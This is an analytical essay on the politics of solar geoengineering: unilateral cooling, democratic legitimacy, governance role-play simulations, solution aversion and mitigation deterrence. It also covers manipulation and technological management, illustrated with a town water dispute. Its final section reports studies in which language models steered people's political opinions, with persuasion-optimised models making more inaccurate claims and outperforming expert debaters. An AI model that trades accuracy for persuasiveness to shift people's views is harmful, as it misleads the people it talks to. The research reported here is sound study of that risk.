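A technology that lets a few countries cool the planet without waiting for the rest also lets them choose everyone's temperature. Suppose one country wants 0.3°C of cooling, a second 0.6°C and a third 1°C, and each can afford to inject the particles alone. Once the third country has acted, the other two have no reason to add anything, and the world gets 1°C of cooling. The first two can change that only by persuading, paying or threatening the third, or by deliberately warming the planet again. Cutting emissions poses the opposite problem,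 because each country benefits from everyone else's cuts and is tempted to make too few of its own.

The number of countries that could do this is uncertain. In *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), Harvard's Salata Institute reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Möller and Young dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests an outlier in an otherwise orderly system, and they worry more about great powers. The United States could launch from its military bases and airstrips around the world without anyone's cooperation, and they think China's investments in foreign transport may soon put it in a similar position. Lazard observes in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

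A few countries could probably start solar geoengineering, but doing it well would take many more. Möller and Young point out that the computer models with the best results assume that countries will cooperate for at least 100 years. McLaren and Corry (2021) note in *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order* that some modellers simplify further and assume a single planner for the whole world. These assumptions are sensible for working out what particles do to the climate, but they leave out the politics that the technology is supposed to make unnecessary.

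### Whether a technology can be undemocratic

*Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix* (Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues, 2013) argued that aerosol injection suits autocratic government and would put democracies under great strain. The paper borrowed a distinction from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Some technologies have political effects because someone chose them for that purpose, as when a factory owner installs new machinery to weaken a union. Others are political by nature, because they require a certain kind of rule or fit it much better than any other. The atom bomb, for example, needs a central chain of command and a lot of surveillance. The paper put aerosol injection in the same class as the bomb, but not gentler methods that people could use locally and reverse quickly.

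Horton and colleagues reply that no technology leads inevitably to one kind of politics. People once expected information technology to liberate everyone, and now many fear that others will use it to watch and control them. A technology's political effects depend largely on how engineers design it and who controls it, and nobody has yet built a system for injecting aerosols. This is a good answer to the claim that autocracy is inevitable. But Szerszynski and colleagues were less absolute than their title, and wrote that the technology would be "strongly compatible" with autocratic control. Showing that a democratic version is conceivable doesn't show that it is likely, and Horton and colleagues say they don't claim it would be democratic in practice.

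Horton and colleagues also accuse their opponents of judging geoengineering by the standard of deliberative democracy without admitting it. No country lets all its citizens reason together about every decision, so any large technology would fail that test. Horton and colleagues would rather compare two imperfect worlds, one with solar geoengineering and one without.

That is a fairer comparison, but several of the 2013 objections still apply. Szerszynski and colleagues count free elections, national sovereignty and the ability to get redress in court among the features of democracy, and none of these requires much deliberation. Someone who wants only a vote and a right to sue has reason to worry about a programme run by a foreign government, particularly if no court can establish what damage it did.

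### Blaming someone for the weather

Szerszynski and colleagues expect aerosol injection to produce new climates, with winners and losers, rather than simply cancel global warming. Resources' *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification* adds that how benefits and harms are distributed would depend on the method, its goals and how well countries cooperate.

Horton and colleagues answer that ordinary climate policy has unequal effects too. The Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 2°C, or even 1.5°C, suits some countries better than a higher or lower limit would. This is true, but people may not see the two cases as alike. A country that gets less rain because others sprayed particles will probably say that they took it. It may be less likely to say this if its rain decreased because others stopped burning coal, since their pollution had caused the extra rain.

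It would also be hard to prove that aerosol injections caused a particular harm. Szerszynski and colleagues think nobody could do so definitively, even in principle. Scientists would have to compare the actual weather with a computer simulation of a world without the particles, and whoever lost the argument could dispute the simulation. Small trials beforehand wouldn't settle much, because their effects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather. Horton and colleagues reply that scientists already estimate how much global warming contributed to particular weather events, and could do the same for aerosols.

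Estimates of this kind would help up to a point. Suppose a region used to have a severe drought every twenty years on average, and after the injections begin it has one every ten years. If scientists can rule out other causes, they can say that the injections doubled the risk and that about half of the droughts would not have happened otherwise, but they can't say which half. Such an estimate may be enough to set an insurance premium, but not to tell farmers whether a foreign government ruined this year's harvest. Establishing even the doubling would take many decades of weather records or a good deal of trust in the models.

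Horton and colleagues also suggest compensation funds that pay for losses without establishing their cause. A fund could, for example, pay every farmer hit by drought. Countries would still have to agree on who pays into it and which losses count, which is the kind of bargaining solar geoengineering was meant to avoid.

Horton and colleagues' reply about uncertainty in general is stronger. Deciding under deep uncertainty is hard for everyone, and Szerszynski and colleagues never showed that democracies are worse at it than other governments. Horton and colleagues cite the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that democracies are stable because no party is permanently out of power and no policy is permanently ruled out.

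Aerosol injection is an awkward case for Przeworski's argument, however. If voters elected a government to end a long-running programme and it did so at once, the warming that the programme had masked would quickly return. The government could wind the programme down slowly instead, but then its successors would have to keep to the plan. Voters could still change the policy, but much less freely than they can change a tax.

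### Nobody can opt out

Szerszynski and colleagues also think solar geoengineering favours closed government because a decision about the whole planet leaves little room for people who want no part in it. Horton and colleagues think this objection misunderstands democracy. A factory owner can't opt out of a pollution law, and the law would be useless if he could. They quote Rousseau's view that founding a state requires everyone's consent, but that people afterwards consent to its laws by living there.

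This argument works well within a country but is harder to apply to the planet, because there is no world government, and people who disliked its climate policy couldn't move elsewhere if there were one. Horton and colleagues extend the argument to international bodies only to the extent that those bodies reflect democratic values, and they accept that global democracy won't arrive soon.

Their larger concession is that if one state or a handful of states cooled the planet against everyone else's wishes, it would threaten democracy, because people would have no meaningful say in something that affects them greatly. They add that geoengineering isn't unusual in this, since much of democratic politics consists of restraining unilateral action. But the hope of avoiding climate politics depends on a few countries going ahead without general agreement. If those countries have to wait for agreement,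 the technology may still be useful, but it doesn't remove the need to negotiate.

Szerszynski and colleagues also fear that experts would take over, because few people would understand the climate models and those who did would form a closed group. Horton and colleagues describe three ways democracies already rely on experts. Independent commissions have recommended which American military bases to close, but Congress made the final decision. Environmental agencies set limits on pollutants themselves, and elected politicians appoint their leaders and can remove them. Judges on constitutional courts answer directly to hardly anyone, but elected representatives can appoint them and the public can criticise what they do. Horton and colleagues also cite research in which ordinary people understood geoengineering's technical issues well enough to discuss them.

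Rule by experts is therefore avoidable, but in all three arrangements the experts get their authority from an elected government. An international aerosol programme wouldn't have one, so the public couldn't vote out the people responsible for it, even if they knew a lot about it.

Horton and colleagues point out that centralised decisions needn't be authoritarian. In the US, for example, the federal government sets standards for air quality and the states carry them out. Every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. They think that early talk of a climate emergency, in which someone would have to act at once, may have encouraged the fear of dictatorship, and that researchers have since turned to scenarios in which the cooling increases slowly. They also imagine many loosely coordinated actors each contributing a little, with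 nobody in charge.

This last suggestion doesn't help the countries that want less cooling. With nobody in charge, the country that wants the most cooling still sets the temperature. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence that countries can cooperate, but its parties all wanted to keep the ozone layer. With solar geoengineering, countries would first have to agree on what they wanted, and Szerszynski and colleagues find it hard to imagine that they could.

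### Changing purposes

In 2012 someone dumped 110 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea off the Canadian coast. People variously described this as geoengineering, ocean restoration and salmon enhancement. Szerszynski and colleagues use the case to show that whether an act counts as geoengineering depends on its purpose, which people may disagree about or change their minds about. A programme that began as protection against warming might later serve military, nationalistic or commercial aims. If it did, it would be unclear what people had agreed to at the start.

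Horton and colleagues reply that governments could regulate the material, the amount and the place of release, and ignore the motive. They add that criminal law routinely deals with intentions. They also regard changes of purpose as normal. For example, governments set up the international whaling regime to keep whaling sustainable, but it has since become a regime for ending whaling.

This solves the regulatory problem but doesn't fully solve the consent problem. A country that dislikes the new purpose of a whaling agreement can leave the agreement. But if a country agrees to a little cooling to lower peak global warming, and its partners later decide to offset all the warming, it will get the extra cooling even if it leaves.

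The purpose of solar geoengineering is more likely to shift when states are rivals. Möller and Young argue that a country could use the threat of starting or withholding an aerosol programme much as states threaten each other with nuclear weapons, even though using those weapons would be disastrous for both sides. They reject the view, held by many geoengineering researchers, that aerosols could not be used as a weapon because no one can aim them at a single region and they would harm the user as well. They cite interviews in which national security professionals compared the technology to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They add that members in US congressional hearings have often asked whether rival powers are researching it, rather than whether it could help against climate change.

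Szerszynski and colleagues also expect commercial pressure. Companies could patent techniques, design particles, build delivery systems, monitor the results or sell financial products for compensation. In 2011 a British project called SPICE abandoned a trial of a delivery system, partly because of an earlier patent application involving a team member. Horton and colleagues reply that solar geoengineering would cost so little that it offers perhaps less opportunity for private gain than any other way of managing climate risk. They are probably right that the total gain would be small, but a small industry can still lobby hard for its own survival, and this one's customers could not safely stop buying its product.

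### Three attempts to agree

Horton and colleagues think countries could govern solar geoengineering together, as they govern much else, but Szerszynski and colleagues doubt it. There is no real geoengineering programme to test this on, so researchers have tried role-play. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on a programme on climate cooling, including studies of governance. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes the largest of these studies, led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

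The project began with four scenarios set in 2036. In one, an international agreement not to use aerosols comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In the third, misinformation destabilises a research programme in the Arctic. In the last, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the accusation. More than 250 policymakers, scientists, campaigners and members of the public contributed through interviews and workshops, while 22 experts separately worked through a structured analysis. They assumed that emissions would stay close to their present course, since rapid cuts might make the question irrelevant. The Centre for Future Generations found that in all four scenarios, alliances, the cost of living, self-defence or rivalry shaped decisions more than climate science did.

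The second part of the project was three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds. In them, 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and people from civil society played governments and other actors, each with their own aims and red lines. They couldn't agree on a framework for governing aerosol injection in any of the three simulations. Sovereignty and strategic competition, not concern for the climate, drove the talks. Players representing states used the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. Players often overlooked the scientists in the room, especially early on, and unchecked misinformation made consensus harder. Countries without the means to produce or check evidence themselves couldn't take part on equal terms.

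The simulation is limited evidence of how real negotiations would go. The players had only two days to write a treaty, and most of them were not people who would negotiate a real one. Three failures in three runs also don't show how often real governments would fail. *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), the researchers' presentation of the method to the British International Studies Association, explains that many simulations push players towards the best solution, whereas this one left the outcome open to explore, among other things, where governance might fail. The organisers set the conditions to mirror today's international tensions, and Young and Möller had already argued that research should start from rivalry. Rivalry therefore dominated the talks partly because of the design.

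Role-play is better at showing how talks might fail than how likely they are to fail. For example, someone who has thought only about particles and temperatures might not have foreseen the dispute over what counts as research, but a government that wants to keep its options open would have an obvious use for it. The simulations also suggested where cooperation might begin, including shared principles for research and better monitoring. The Centre for Future Generations makes a sensible case for monitoring, since countries that want to use aerosols and countries that want to prevent their use both need to know who is releasing what.

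Neither the scenarios nor the simulations support the idea that a technical option would make climate politics unnecessary. Instead of arguing about cars or coal, the players had to decide who may act and whom to believe, and they found that no easier.

### When the remedy changes what people believe

A technical solution meant to get around a disagreement without changing anyone's opinion might change opinions just by being available. People sometimes deny a problem because they dislike its remedy, which the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call solution aversion. If some people reject climate science because they expect it to lead to taxes and regulation, a remedy they like better might make them more willing to accept the science.

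In one of the four studies in *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and evaluated a policy for dealing with the problem, which the researchers varied. When the policy emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 per cent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When it emphasised the free market, for instance innovative green technology, 55 per cent did. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014).

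Liberals showed an aversion too. In a study about violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

A gap of 33 percentage points is very large to result from reading a few sentences about policy, and the samples were small. Duke reports 120 to 188 participants per experiment. If about half were Republicans, split between the two policies, each percentage is based on only 30 to 47 people. With 40 in each group, the margin of error on the gap would be about 20 points either way, so the effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

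More recent evidence suggests that the effect is much smaller in general. In a *Nature Climate Change* study, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. In five earlier replication studies with 3,216 people, the same team had found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuade anyone. The studies measured environmental attitudes and behaviour, not belief in a single forecast, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Campbell and Kay's. Even so, they give little reason to expect that the right remedy will persuade a third of one party without changing the other's views.

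It is also unclear whether opponents of regulation would like solar geoengineering. Campbell and Kay's second policy combined new technology with free markets. Aerosol injection is a new technology, but governments would probably have to run it, and someone who distrusts governments with a carbon tax may also distrust them to control how much sunlight reaches the ground.

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Their working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, gives the details. Each person first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative. The third, for comparison, was about developers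 paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read a report of a scientific study, which the researchers had put together from real ones. According to the report, carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so planned limits on emissions wouldn't prevent disaster.

Kahan and colleagues expected the news stories to affect people differently depending on their values. They compared hierarchical and individualistic people, who tend to admire commerce and industry, with egalitarian and communitarian people, who tend to be suspicious of both. The two groups disagreed less about whether the scientific study was sound after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter limits.

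At first sight this is just what solution aversion would predict, but the details are less encouraging:

- The admirers of industry rated the study 0.17 points higher on the researchers' scale after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter limits. The egalitarians rated it 0.20 points lower. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people becoming more doubtful about the science.
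- The two groups were about as far apart after reading about geoengineering as after reading about traffic lights. Geoengineering avoided the extra division that the call for stricter limits had caused, mainly in the United States, but it didn't reduce the division that was there already.
- The gap between the groups in how much they worried about climate change itself didn't vary significantly with the story they had read.

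The egalitarians' reaction also looks like solution aversion. They found the evidence less convincing when it came from scientists who said emissions cuts would not be enough and proposed geoengineering than when it came with a remedy they liked. A technical option may therefore make the evidence more convincing to one side and less convincing to the other by about the same amount. Kahan and colleagues viewed this more favourably, because they wanted people with different values to consider the evidence with equally open minds, whichever way their opinions moved.

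In *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, published on the website Skeptical Science, Skuce (2015) objected that the premise of the experiment was wrong. He argued that the invented news story bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion on geoengineering or even to what its advocates think. This matters for predicting how people would react to honest reporting, but less for the narrower claim that a remedy can affect how people judge evidence. The result is also difficult to apply to aerosols, because the pictures in the story showed machines that remove carbon from the air and a vessel that whitens clouds. Readers might feel differently about particles in the stratosphere.

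### Whether it weakens efforts to cut emissions

Mitigation deterrence occurs when the prospect of a technical remedy weakens efforts to cut emissions. Critics of geoengineering often call it a moral hazard, by analogy with people who take less care once they have insurance. It can do harm even if geoengineering is never used. For example, a finance minister who expects cheap cooling in twenty years has a reason to keep a coal plant open now, and the plant's carbon will be in the air even if the cooling never comes.

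Deterrence would be a problem even if the cooling did come. Suppose particles mask half a degree of warming, and governments respond by emitting enough extra carbon dioxide to cause half a degree more. The temperature is the same as without either, but the sea is more acidic and the world depends more heavily on the particles. A cheap remedy would be a good reason to spend somewhat less on an expensive one if both did the same job, but aerosols do only part of what emissions cuts do.

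Kahan and colleagues looked for this effect and found a small change in the opposite direction. People who had read about geoengineering were more worried about climate change than people who had read about traffic lights, by 0.13 points on a standardised scale. This is decent evidence that a news story about geoengineering doesn't make readers complacent about the danger. But the researchers measured how serious people thought the problem was, not what they were willing to give up to solve it. Someone could finish the story more worried about the climate but less willing to pay a carbon tax, because they had learned that there might be another solution.

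Governments and companies also make most of the decisions that matter here, and they have more to gain from delay than a newspaper reader has. Horton and colleagues consider this a more serious worry than profiteering. They think it naive to suppose that companies dependent on fossil fuels would never use solar geoengineering to weaken climate policy, since such companies had already tried this with carbon capture and storage, though only partially and without success. But when they wrote in 2018, the same industries had not promoted solar geoengineering, nor had they taken up adaptation, which they could have used for the same purpose. Szerszynski and colleagues thought it too simple to accuse advocates of geoengineering research of protecting the fossil fuel business, but they expected vested interests to use the technology.

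Members of the British public who took part in a dialogue on solar geoengineering research drew up six principles for researchers, including that the research must not distract from reducing emissions (Natural Environment Research Council, NERC, 2026). They also doubted whether anyone could follow the principles.

The 22 experts who worked on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios judged the use of aerosols defensible only alongside faster emissions cuts, and the Centre adds that there must also be a credible way to end the programme. On this view, aerosols could give climate policy more time but couldn't replace it. Governments would still have to reach the agreements on emissions that they failed to reach in Antalya, as well as further agreements on the temperature, compensation and when to stop. If the prospect of cooling makes them less willing to agree on emissions, they will also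 be less likely to meet the experts' condition for using aerosols.

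## When changing people's options is manipulation or a loss of agency

A country that cools the planet changes the conditions other countries live under without persuading them of anything. Manipulation usually means acting on a person's thinking, which a technical fix doesn't seem to do, though people might still call it manipulation.

Suppose a town of 20,000 households is divided over water rationing. One side wants to limit each household to 275 litres a day, about a third less than most use now, and the other wants no limit. Some supporters of rationing only want to keep the taps running, while others think wasting water is wrong or don't want the town to grow. The council could end the dispute with a desalination plant or a pump that enforces the limit, and it could do either openly or in secret.

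### What manipulation is

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that one can influence a person's decision in two ways, by changing their options or by changing how they understand them. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work longer hours in summer. She can argue that customers shop later on long days, so the team would earn more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay, which changes the team's options. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can still refuse. Threatening to fire them would be coercion, because it would leave them only one acceptable option. Even then, they would know what was happening and why they were complying.

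Manipulation, on this account, is hidden influence that steers someone's decision in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Susser and colleagues imagine a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him, not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. These friends have manipulated him when he decides not to drink, even though he agrees that it is the better decision.

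The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. By that test, the friends with the martinis seem to be manipulating, and the friends with the articles probably aren't.

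Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as people imagine, but hardly anything people ordinarily call manipulation. If it means any influence that isn't rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. The hidden-influence account also misses some cases. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and boys who pressure a friend to smoke aren't hiding anything. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation.

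A nudge is a subtle change in how someone presents a choice. For example, a surgeon may tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10 per cent die. The patient's options stay the same, but the operation seems more attractive. A desalination plant, by contrast, adds an option without changing how anyone thinks about the others. Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but perverts the way the person reaches decisions. If he was right, adding an option can't by itself be manipulation.

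But a fix can mislead people without changing their beliefs, because it can make a true belief false. If a new supply ends a town's water shortage and nobody tells a resident, she will go on believing there is a shortage when there no longer is one.

### Four ways to build a plant

If the council proposes the plant openly, it publishes the price, explains what the leftover brine may do to the bay, and warns that more water may bring more people. Residents then choose between the plant, rationing and doing nothing. None of the accounts gives a reason to call this manipulation. The council has done what the manager did when she offered overtime. A resident who thinks waste is wrong may regret the result, since she will now live among people who water their lawns without thinking about the waste. But she was outvoted on what kind of town it should be, without anyone tampering with her judgement.

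The council could also build the same plant some way outside the town without announcing it. The taps would keep running, and residents would assume that the winter had been wet. The philosopher Alan Strudler thinks you manipulate someone if you change their behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it. The water supply doesn't work that way, because the water would flow just as well if everyone knew where it came from. Utilities also replace equipment all the time without telling their customers.

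The plant met no opposition because it was secret. Some residents would have objected to its price or to the growth it would bring. The council has mostly kept them from making a decision about the plant, rather than distorting their decision. This is a technocratic bypass, in which experts or machines settle a question of values as if it were a technical one, without authority from the people affected. It is also manipulation if the council wants residents to go on believing in the wet winter, for instance so that they vote against rationing without asking questions. A family that spends its savings on a rainwater tank because it thinks the town may run out of water has a complaint even if the council never meant to mislead anyone.

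In another version, the council announces the plant in a leaflet that contains only true statements but doesn't mention that water bills will rise by a fifth. The accounts agree that this is manipulation, because residents don't know that someone has selected the facts to steer them, and they end up with a false idea of what the plant costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists understating an option's disadvantages among everyday manipulative tactics. Every leaflet leaves something out, and some omissions, such as the colour of the pipes, are harmless. A fair test is whether the council left a fact out because knowing it might have changed residents' minds. The fault here is entirely in the leaflet, and the council could have avoided it by describing the same plant honestly.

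It is harder to say what is wrong if the council hides nothing but chooses the plant to make its opponents' position unworkable. Suppose it could have a small plant that runs only in dry years, but it signs a 30-year contract for a large one to make rationing pointless. The contract costs £6 million a year however much water the town takes. The town uses 3 million cubic metres a year, so the water costs £2 per cubic metre, and a household that uses 150 cubic metres pays £300. If rationing cut everyone's use by a third, the same £6 million would be spread over 2 million cubic metres, at £3 each. A household that cut its use to 100 cubic metres would still pay £300. Supporters of rationing used to argue that it would save people money, and the council has deliberately made that false.

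Residents who know all this are not under hidden influence or acting on false beliefs. If the council instead told them it had chosen the large plant because it was more reliable, the philosopher Radim Belohrad would probably call that manipulation, since he thinks manipulators always hide their real intentions. The candid version is also objectionable, but it is closer to coercion, because it works by making an alternative so unattractive that people give it up.

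The council is at fault because it uses one decision to ensure that later ones won't matter. If the majority changes its mind in five years, it will still have to pay for the plant for another twenty-five. The motive alone can't make the contract wrong, because wanting the other side to lose is normal in politics. Some supporters of cultivated meat, for example, may hope that it will make a ban on slaughter easier to pass. A council that signed the same contract because no builder offered a shorter one would leave residents just as stuck, although they could at least expect that council to help them look for a way out.

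### A pump that makes overuse impossible

Supporters of rationing could use technology too. Suppose they win the vote, and the council fits every house with a pump that stops after 275 litres a day. One side has still imposed a single rule on the whole town, though unlike an ordinary rule nobody can break it, so the pumps don't avoid the disagreement.

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for governing conduct by making unwanted acts impossible instead of forbidding them. His *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019) gives the example of Gatwick airport, which closed for two days in December 2018 after someone sighted a drone nearby. Some people wanted new rules, and the government announced that it would extend the no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted equipment that would make it impossible to fly a drone there at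 all. Such equipment would limit what people can do without setting a rule about what they ought to do.

Brownsword's worry about this goes back to *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006), which starts from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. In the novel, a state institute uses aversion therapy to cure Alex, a teenage thug, of violence. The chaplain protests that Alex is no longer a wrongdoer but is also no longer capable of moral choice. He would even say that choosing wrong is better than being conditioned to do right. Brownsword thinks this goes too far, because people have to be alive and reasonably safe before they can lead a moral life. He defends the weaker claim that it is better for people to choose to do right, for the right reason, than to be conditioned to do it.

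He argues that citizens in an ordinary society can shape its moral character by helping to make the rules and by deciding whether to obey them. A society run entirely by technological management would remove both chances. The pump removes only the second, since residents voted on the limit. But a household that used to save water for its neighbours' sake now saves it because it has to, and so does the household next door that never cared.

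A resident may need 350 litres on a day when she has to wash a sick parent's bedding. She could break a legal limit and explain herself afterwards, but a technical limit would stop her. Brownsword urges extreme caution about technical fixes that stop people from doing what they believe in good faith to be morally required.

He looked for a compromise but didn't find one that satisfied him. Regulators could use technology only to catch offenders, but if people were certain to be caught, most would obey out of fear. Or regulators could make only the most serious crimes impossible, which would save lives but remove the choice where it matters most morally. He also considered giving everyone protective clothing, so that Alex could still attack people but couldn't hurt them. He thought a critic could answer that Alex won't learn to do right unless he can do real wrong.

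Like the protective clothing, the desalination plant removes an occasion for being considerate. When water is scarce, someone who takes a long shower leaves less for the neighbours, but once the plant is running, the shower no longer deprives them. Yet hardly anyone would keep a town short of water so that its residents could practise thrift. With the pump, people do lose a chance to do right by choice, and that loss is real, but it is a weak reason to preserve a danger or a shortage that someone could remove.

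### Whether agency can be counted

William Lucy, another legal scholar, is concerned with how much room people have to act at all. His *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (2024) describes agency as knowing about the world, deliberating about it and having some control over how one acts in it. Autonomy is more demanding because it also involves judging one's own desires. Law gives people a rule and leaves them able to break it, so it relies on their agency in a way that technological management does not.

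Lucy imagines technology replacing much of private law overnight. Contracts execute automatically, and electronic boundaries called geofences keep people off each other's land. Infallible self-driving cars and AI surgeons make negligence impossible, and a digital register shows beyond dispute who owns what. If everything else stayed the same, people would seem to have less agency, because they would no longer decide whether to perform a contract, drive carefully or challenge a record of ownership.

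One objection is that people freed from these chores could use their agency on something more fulfilling. Lucy thinks this unlikely because the companies developing the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. Another objection is that the agency would pass to the machines, so the total would stay the same. Lucy accepts that machines can be agents in his undemanding sense but thinks human agency matters more, because machines are tools, valuable only for what they do for us.

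Lucy also responds to the possible objection that agency can't be counted, using a method that the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter developed for measuring freedom. They divide the number of actions a person is free to perform by the number that she is either free to perform or prevented by others from performing. Suppose one person can walk down a street, take a neighbour's orange juice and walk away, while a geofence stops another from taking the juice. The first scores 3/3 and the second 2/3. Lucy admits that doing this for a real society would be very complicated.

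The method's result also depends on everything else staying the same. The pump takes away one kind of action, using more than 275 litres, but if neighbours use up all the water, a resident can't wash, cook or go on living in the town. Lucy notes that cars unable to exceed the speed limit would prevent deaths and injuries, and dead people have no agency. A full count might therefore favour the pump and the car. His argument is more convincing if agency has value apart from the good or harm people do with it, because then people lose something even if all they can no longer do is break a sensible rule. He recognises that his argument may need this claim, but he doesn't defend it at length.

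In *Materializing Morality*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2006) questions whether there is an uninfluenced choice to protect. He argues that technology always shapes what people do, whether or not its designers meant it to. Speed bumps are meant to slow drivers down, but revolving doors, which were meant to keep out draughts, also kept out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek defends Hans Achterhuis, who wanted designers to build moral aims into objects, for instance by making showerheads that save water. Critics said that this attacked human freedom and dignity. Verbeek replies that laws limit freedom too, and that few people protest against laws prohibiting murder.

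This reply misses part of the objection, because people can disobey a law. Deliberate influence also isn't always acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this point about nudges with a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who uses the crowding to push a rival for a job out the door has still wronged him.

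Verbeek is more persuasive about what should follow. He concedes that laws come about democratically and that moral aims built into technology usually don't. But if the public ignores how objects influence people, designers will decide that influence alone, which is itself a kind of technocracy. He therefore favours bringing users, pressure groups and companies together with designers while the product can still change, though he accepts that they won't foresee every effect. Residents consulted about the pump might ask for a button that lets a household exceed the limit and pay a charge. That would restore most of the choice an ordinary law would have left them.

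### Changing people's motives in secret

A technical fix could also act on the residents themselves. For example, the council could put a harmless drug in the water that makes people care more about their neighbours, so that they use less without knowing why. No drug does this reliably, but philosophers have long debated the idea, which they call moral enhancement. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that if safe moral enhancements became available, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, like fluoride in the water supply.

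The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be covert. He treats compulsory enhancement as a public health measure, and holds that a secret programme would promote liberty, utility, equality and even autonomy better than an open one. This is more plausible than it sounds, because both programmes are compulsory and only the open one would have to find and punish people who refused.

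Susser and colleagues would consider drugging the water a clear case of hidden influence. It is harder to count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because a drug that brings people's desires and emotions closer to what they should be doesn't make them fall short of any standard. The articles about calories raise the same difficulty. If secretly drugging a town is manipulation, as nearly everyone would say, then people can be manipulated into being better, and Noggle's account is incomplete.

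Someone who finds the secret programme intolerable can accept Crutchfield's reasoning and conclude instead that moral enhancement shouldn't be compulsory. His claim that secrecy protects autonomy is also doubtful. Brownsword asks why regulators who had secretly engineered their citizens to behave well shouldn't tell them. One risk is that the citizens would rebel or demand a say. If the programme has to be secret because people would reject it, secrecy prevents them from exercising their autonomy.

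The philosopher John Harris, a critic of moral enhancement in general, argued in 2011 that doing right is a virtue only if people are free to do wrong. This is a strong objection to a drug that makes selfish acts impossible, but a weaker one to a drug that only strengthens concern for others, since a considerate person still decides what to do.

The drug is also objectionable because the residents disagree about whether they have a duty to use less water, and it would turn opponents of rationing into supporters without giving them a reason to change their minds. A desalination plant would not alter their views. The former opponents would probably not complain afterwards, but that would be no evidence that the council had been right, because the drug would have altered the judgement they needed in order to complain.

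### Whether persuasion by AI would be more respectful

The council could instead ask an AI system to talk to the residents and try to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models tried to persuade people to adopt a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

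Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training had a larger effect, making models up to 51 per cent more persuasive. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

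Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

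Newer AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised with the AI. Participants reading the claims could hardly tell which were accurate.

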